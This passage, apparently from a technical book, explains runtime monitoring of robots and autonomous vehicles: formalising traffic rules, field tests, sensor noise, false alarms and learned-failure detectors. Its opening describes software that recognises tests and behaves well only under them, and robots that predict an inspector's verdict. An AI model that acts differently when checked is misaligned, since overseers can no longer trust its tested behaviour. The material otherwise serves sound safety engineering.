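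Both kinds of evidence can go out of date once manufacturers know how the module works, particularly if they lose sales when it rejects their robots. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The software only had to recognise the test, which is far easier than predicting the inspector's verdict, as the robots in the proofs do. A hospital that publishes its module, or has used the same one for years, should therefore draw a new sample rather than rely on the old error rate.

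## What monitors on real robots can and cannot judge

Computability is rarely a problem when checking traffic rules. A monitor that has the positions and speeds of the nearby cars can check most rules with a few comparisons and a little memory, whatever program controls the car. If its result is wrong, the cause is more likely to be a sensor error or a rule whose meaning nobody had settled.

### How a sentence of law becomes a formula

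German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to "pull up safely even if" the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops (quoted in Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*). A monitor cannot measure "enough", so in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues translate such rules in two steps. They first write the rule in logic, with "keeps a safe distance" as a single statement that is true or false at each moment, and then define that statement in terms of position, velocity and acceleration.

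The logical part is short: at every moment, the distance is safe. This is a safety property, so a single unsafe moment violates it for good. A simple definition of "safe" is

d > v·r + v²/2a − w²/2b

where d is the gap, v is the car's own speed, r is its reaction time and a is how hard it can brake. The car in front has speed w and brakes at b. The first two terms give the car's stopping distance, calculated as for the delivery robot, and the last is the distance that the car in front covers before it stops. (This version assumes that the car in front brakes at least as hard as the one behind.)

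Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second:

| Reaction time | Own braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8.3 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.9 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | Stops dead | 76.0 m |

At a gap of 40 metres and with a one-second reaction time, the car behind complies if we assume it brakes at 8 m/s², but violates the rule if we assume 6 m/s². The law's wording also leaves open what "stops" means. A gap of 28 metres is enough if the car in front brakes hard, but the car behind needs 76 metres if the car in front hits a fallen tree.

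Rizaldi and colleagues define their terms in the proof assistant Isabelle, which also generates the monitor's code. This protects against mistakes in the mathematics, but it cannot establish that one second is the right reaction time, because that isn't a mathematical question.

Chinese law gives numbers instead. On an expressway, a car travelling faster than 100 km/h must stay at least 100 metres behind the next one. Below 100 km/h, the driver may shorten the gap "appropriately", but never to less than 50 metres. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, turn this into

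(v > 100 km/h and d > 100 m) or (v ≤ 100 km/h and d > 50 m)

The formula needs no reaction time or braking rate. It also has no term for "appropriately", so a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog passes with a gap of 51 metres. Near the threshold, a small measurement error can change the verdict. A car following at 60 metres and 99.5 km/h complies, but the monitor reports a violation if the car's speed sensor reads 1 km/h too high.

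### What recorded driving can tell us about a formula

Researchers can test a formalised rule on recordings of human drivers. In 2020, Esterle and colleagues tested German rules for dual carriageways on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China, with the reaction time set to one second. Software translated each formula into an automaton, as with the delivery robot's ten-minute rule.

| Rule | German recordings | Chinese recordings |
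|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car in front | Violated about 8% of the time | Violated about 4% of the time |
| Keep a safe distance from the car behind when changing lanes | Violated in about a quarter of lane changes | Similar |
| Let cars merge alternately where a lane ends | Violated by about 1% of vehicles | Violated by more than 2% |

These figures depend on the formula as well as the drivers. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including the reaction time. They treat a violation rate close to 100% as a probable sign of a mistake in the formula, and the recordings did help them find mistakes in their definitions. A rate of 8% is harder to interpret, because the drivers may have been careless or one second may be too strict for people who can see the brake lights of three cars ahead.

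Yu and colleagues use recorded driving to choose thresholds. Chinese law forbids driving on the line between two lanes, but a car has to cross that line to change lanes, and the law doesn't specify how long it may take. In their recordings from congested Chinese highways, cars spent 0.8 to 8.8 seconds on the line. Yu and colleagues set the limit at six seconds because drivers completed 99.92% of lane changes within that time.

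Taking thresholds from recorded traffic is reasonable for lane changes, where the law sets none and most drivers presumably do nothing wrong. As a general method, it would treat whatever most drivers do as legal. One car in the same recordings was doing 70 km/h only 8.12 metres, or about 0.4 seconds, behind the car in front. The law requires 50 metres, and Yu and colleagues report that many cars in the congested traffic violated this rule. If they had taken the distance threshold from the recordings too, such gaps might have passed.

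Some rules also depend on what the driver intends. When a car moves towards the left-hand lane, an onlooker cannot tell whether it is only changing lanes or starting to overtake, and different rules apply to each. Yu and colleagues designed their monitor to read the decision from the driving software. Their recordings contained no decisions, so they inferred them for the tests. They counted a sideways speed above 0.25 metres per second as a decision to change lanes. If the car was also less than 20 seconds from hitting a slower one in front, they counted the move as a decision to overtake.

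### Checking a manoeuvre before the car makes it

A driverless car can check its plans as well as its past. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, wrote each possible manoeuvre as a sequence of positions relative to another vehicle: behind it (b), to its left (l), to its right (r) or in front of it (f). Overtaking on the right is then a sequence such as b, r, r, f. They formalised three rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic:

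- Do not overtake on the right, except in congested traffic.
- Do not overtake a vehicle that is slowing down or waiting at a pedestrian crossing.
- Stop if pedestrians are using a crossing or intend to.

The formula for overtaking on the right is

not congested ⇒ □¬(b ∧ ○(b U r U f))

Here □ means "always", ○ means "in the next step" and U means "until". The part in brackets describes a car that is behind another, stays behind until it is on the right, and stays on the right until it is in front. The sequence r, f is allowed because the car was already alongside when the plan began.

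In a simulated scene with one other vehicle and a pedestrian crossing, a four-second plan in one-second steps had 139 possible manoeuvres, of which 83 satisfied the rules. With half-second steps there were 75,441, of which 35,531 satisfied the rules. Each check took about 24 milliseconds, so checking them all would take half an hour, too long for a four-second plan. But a planner needs only one acceptable manoeuvre, and if it tried them in random order, it would find one after about two checks on average. Many of the 75,441 manoeuvres are also practically the same movement, and the program wasted time writing a new file for every check.

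Later work is much faster. In the experiment that *SENTIL* (2026) describes, a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, sat in the boot of a driverless car and monitored 60 specifications during two hours on public roads. It had 11.76 milliseconds to evaluate all 60 before new data arrived. Its computing times stayed stable, and it reported 23 violations. A heavy enough workload will still take too long. In tests of *MakSafe* (2026), a rule checker for road vehicles, computing time generally rose with the number of surrounding vehicles and with how far ahead the checker looked.

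Esterle and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that checking plans one at a time also leaves a loophole. Suppose the car is behind another vehicle and plans to move into the right-hand lane and stay there, which is legal. When it plans again, it is already to the right of the other vehicle, so it may legally pass and move back. Each plan satisfies the rule against overtaking on the right, but the car has still done so. The checker has to remember earlier positions to prevent this.

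Their tests avoided another difficulty by assuming that the car could observe everything around it and that other road users would move with constant acceleration. Both the checker and the planner relied on the second assumption, which fails when a pedestrian stops halfway across the road.

### A field test with virtual traffic

Engineers have to translate a lot of law before a monitor can cover ordinary driving. Yu and colleagues counted 25 articles on driving behaviour in one Chinese regulation and divided them into more than 90 clauses. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model for part of this work, matching 310 legal provisions to features of the road and traffic, such as "T-intersection". With specially trained prompts, the model found about 95% of the features that applied, and about 76% of its matches were correct. Without that training,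 it found just as many, but only 19% of its matches were correct.

A wrong match could make a monitor check a rule that doesn't apply, and a missing match could make it skip one that does. Its verdicts wouldn't show that it had skipped a rule.

Jian and colleagues then put a monitor in the boots of 20 driverless cars from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among virtual vehicles and pedestrians, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. Of the 20 cars, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, for example by changing lanes over a solid white line. More than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians on a crossing. Experts reviewed the monitor's results and confirmed them all.

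Since the scenarios were meant to be difficult, these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary traffic. The monitor's task was also easier than on a normal road, because it received the positions of the car and the virtual road users directly and never had to recognise, for example, an ambulance in heavy rain. The test is good evidence that a monitor can apply traffic law correctly to accurate data, but it did not measure how often the data would be accurate.

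*EvoEye* (2026) is more realistic in this respect. It runs monitors on Baidu's driving system, Apollo, with every stage from perception to control in place, so the monitors have to work despite the system's perception errors.

### Missing readings

At each moment, a standard monitor receives a list of the facts that hold and treats anything not on the list as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows why this is dangerous, using a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste.

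One rule is that the rover must not abandon its mission unless it detects gamma radiation. In the example, the rover heads back to base when gamma radiation is not on the list, so the monitor returns false. If the radiation sensor had failed, the rover might have been right to leave. Another rule is that the rover must at some point inspect a barrel without a cut and go on to the next barrel. The monitor returns true as soon as the rover moves on from a barrel with no cut on the list, although the camera may have missed a cut. Both verdicts are permanent, so later readings from a working sensor cannot correct them.

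Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact with two, such as "gamma radiation is present" and "gamma radiation is absent". If neither is on the list, the monitor has no information either way. A monitor that only records that information is missing may never reach a verdict, so they also describe one that can manage what it observes.

If a parked lorry hides half of a pedestrian crossing, a car's cameras can't detect a pedestrian in that half. A monitor that treats the lack of a detection as proof that the crossing is empty will approve driving on, even though someone may be behind the lorry.

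### Repeated, lost and garbled readings

Readings can also change on their way to the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) mention out-of-order messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory and false readings caused by lost data from drones. They develop a logic to determine which properties a monitor can still judge when a given one of four kinds of noise may have altered the data.

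Their definitions are easy to apply to two traffic rules. For the six-second limit, we assume that the monitor counts readings instead of looking at a clock:

| Noise | Effect on "always keeps a safe distance" | Effect on "at most six seconds on the lane line" |
|---|---|---|
| One reading arrives twice | None | Can create a violation |
| One reading gets lost | Can hide a violation | Can hide or create one |
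| Two neighbouring readings swap places | None | Can hide or create one |
| A wrong reading replaces a correct one | Can hide or create one | Can hide or create one |

If the only reading taken between two separate periods on the line is lost, the monitor treats the two periods as one and may report a false violation of the six-second limit. The safe-distance check is less vulnerable because the monitor checks each reading separately. Adding a timestamp to every reading would make the six-second check much more robust, since the monitor could then detect duplicates and gaps and restore the order.

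A less obvious weakness of the formula for overtaking on the right is that it can flag a car that overtakes legally on the left. Such a car produces a sequence such as b, b, l, l, f, f. If the readings taken alongside are lost, the monitor receives b, b, f, f. The formula allows the period on the right to last zero steps, so the monitor reports that the car overtook on the right. This matters for a monitor that depends on a camera, but hardly matters in Esterle and colleagues' planner, because a planned car cannot jump from behind another vehicle to in front of it.

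Engineers can allow for small measurement errors by widening the threshold into a band. If the sensor measures distance to within two metres and the rule requires at least 50, the monitor can report a violation below 48 metres, accept anything above 52, and treat readings in between as inconclusive. It then never gives a wrong verdict as long as the sensor's error stays within two metres, but it may reach no verdict on a car that follows at 51.

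### How a small error rate becomes many false alarms

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor checks 10 times a second whether the robot is too close to a person, and each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation. At 36,000 checks an hour, the hospital gets about 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If the robot comes too close once a day, the staff will get about 864 false alarms for each real one, and they will soon ignore them all. If a governor stops the robot at every alarm, the robot will deliver very little.

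False alarms increase with the number of rules and how often they are checked. In the *SENTIL* experiment, the monitor ran about 18 million checks an hour on the car. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would have produced about 18,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor reported 23 violations in two hours, so its false-alarm rate must have been far lower.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after three bad checks in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion, so the robot would have a false alarm about once every three years. This rule delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels 30 centimetres at full speed and a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. The monitor would also miss any violation too short to affect three checks.

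Sensor errors are rarely independent. A reflection on a wet floor may look like a person for two seconds, causing 20 bad checks in a row, and the rule of three would not prevent that false alarm. The hospital would learn more by counting false alarms during a week of normal work than by multiplying probabilities.

### Detectors for robots that have learned their behaviour

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction (such as "put the cup on the shelf") into movements. Nobody has written down which movements are correct, so engineers often have no rule for a monitor to check. Instead, they build detectors that estimate whether the robot is failing.

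*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel. To build it, engineers need only some successful runs and a description of the task. It has two parts:

- **Consistency.** The robot's network repeatedly proposes a short series of future actions. Sentinel compares each proposal with the ones before it. If the delivery robot plans to pass the visitors on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, it may end up driving into them, although either side would have been fine.
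- **Progress.** A robot can also be perfectly consistent and get nowhere, for instance by reaching again and again for a cup that has fallen on the floor. Sentinel therefore gives a video of the robot to a vision-language model, which answers questions about whether the task is progressing.

Neither part checks a rule about how the robot should treat people. A delivery robot that drives steadily through a group of visitors would pass both, because its behaviour is consistent and the medicines are getting closer to ward 4. A monitor for "never pushes a person" would catch this if its sensors worked. But that monitor would not flag a robot that stands in the pharmacy all day, while the progress check would, so a hospital would benefit from using both.

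*SAFE* (2025) and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) present detectors of task failure for vision-language-action models. *ReAP* (2026) aims to predict how risky an action is instead of recognising a failure in the camera images. This prediction could give the robot time to do something else.

Engineers can adjust a detector that learns only from successful runs until it flags, say, 5% of such runs, but they cannot use those runs to measure how many failures it will miss. They have to collect failures to measure that, and a good robot produces few. If a detector catches all 20 failures in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

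A detector that catches most failures can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 50, and the detector catches 90% of the failures and flags 5% of the successes. The detector raises 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. If the robot improves and fails at only 10 tasks, the same rates give 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

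### When observers disagree about the rule

Better sensors cannot resolve a disagreement about what the robot ought to do. In van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's 2021 model, each observer judges by her own standards, but a hospital buying a monitor has to decide whose standards to use.

Some traffic laws specify the required distance between vehicles in numbers, while others leave it open to interpretation. Two monitors with the same measurements will agree on whether a car meets the Chinese rule, because the law sets the numbers. Under the German rule, they may disagree about whether a gap of 40 metres is enough, and both can be faithful to the text.

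Courts sometimes supply a number that a traffic rule leaves out. German law allows drivers to overtake only if they are substantially faster than the other vehicle, and a court has interpreted this as at least 10 km/h faster for lorries. Lacking a better figure, Esterle and colleagues applied the same threshold to cars in recordings from Germany and China. Drivers in China violated the rule much more often. Esterle and colleagues suggest that Chinese regulations or customs may differ, which seems likely. If so, some of the "violations" were good driving by local standards.

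German law also contains a conflict that no measurement can resolve. Traffic on a motorway has priority over traffic joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must let each other in alternately. According to Esterle and colleagues, the law doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first. If two engineers choose different rules, their monitors will give opposite verdicts on the same merge. Courts often divide the blame after an accident in such a merge.

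The British Highway Code also contains terms that somebody has to interpret. *Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle* gives "extra care" and a "safe gap" as examples, and notes that human drivers often resolve conflicts by waving each other through. The Code separates what drivers must do from what it only recommends. The system in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) keeps this distinction by labelling each proposed action as required or recommended, which helps a monitor report a missed recommendation without calling it an offence.

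A driver sometimes ought to break a rule. Most people would want a driverless car to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, and Jian and colleagues recommend that future systems allow justified exceptions. Each exception needs its own conditions, such as how close the ambulance must be and whether the other lane is clear, and people can disagree about those too.

Usually no legislator has defined what counts as ethical conduct. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to be considerate, and two experienced nurses watch recordings of 100 trips. They disagree about whether the robot was considerate on 20 of them. On each of those 20 trips, any monitor that answers yes or no will contradict one of the nurses, so at least one nurse will find it wrong on 10 or more trips. Better sensors or more computing power would not change this.

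The hospital can reduce the disagreement by replacing "considerate" with measurable conditions, as it could for "reasonable care". The nurses will then agree on nearly every trip about whether the robot met those conditions, though they may still disagree about whether it was considerate.
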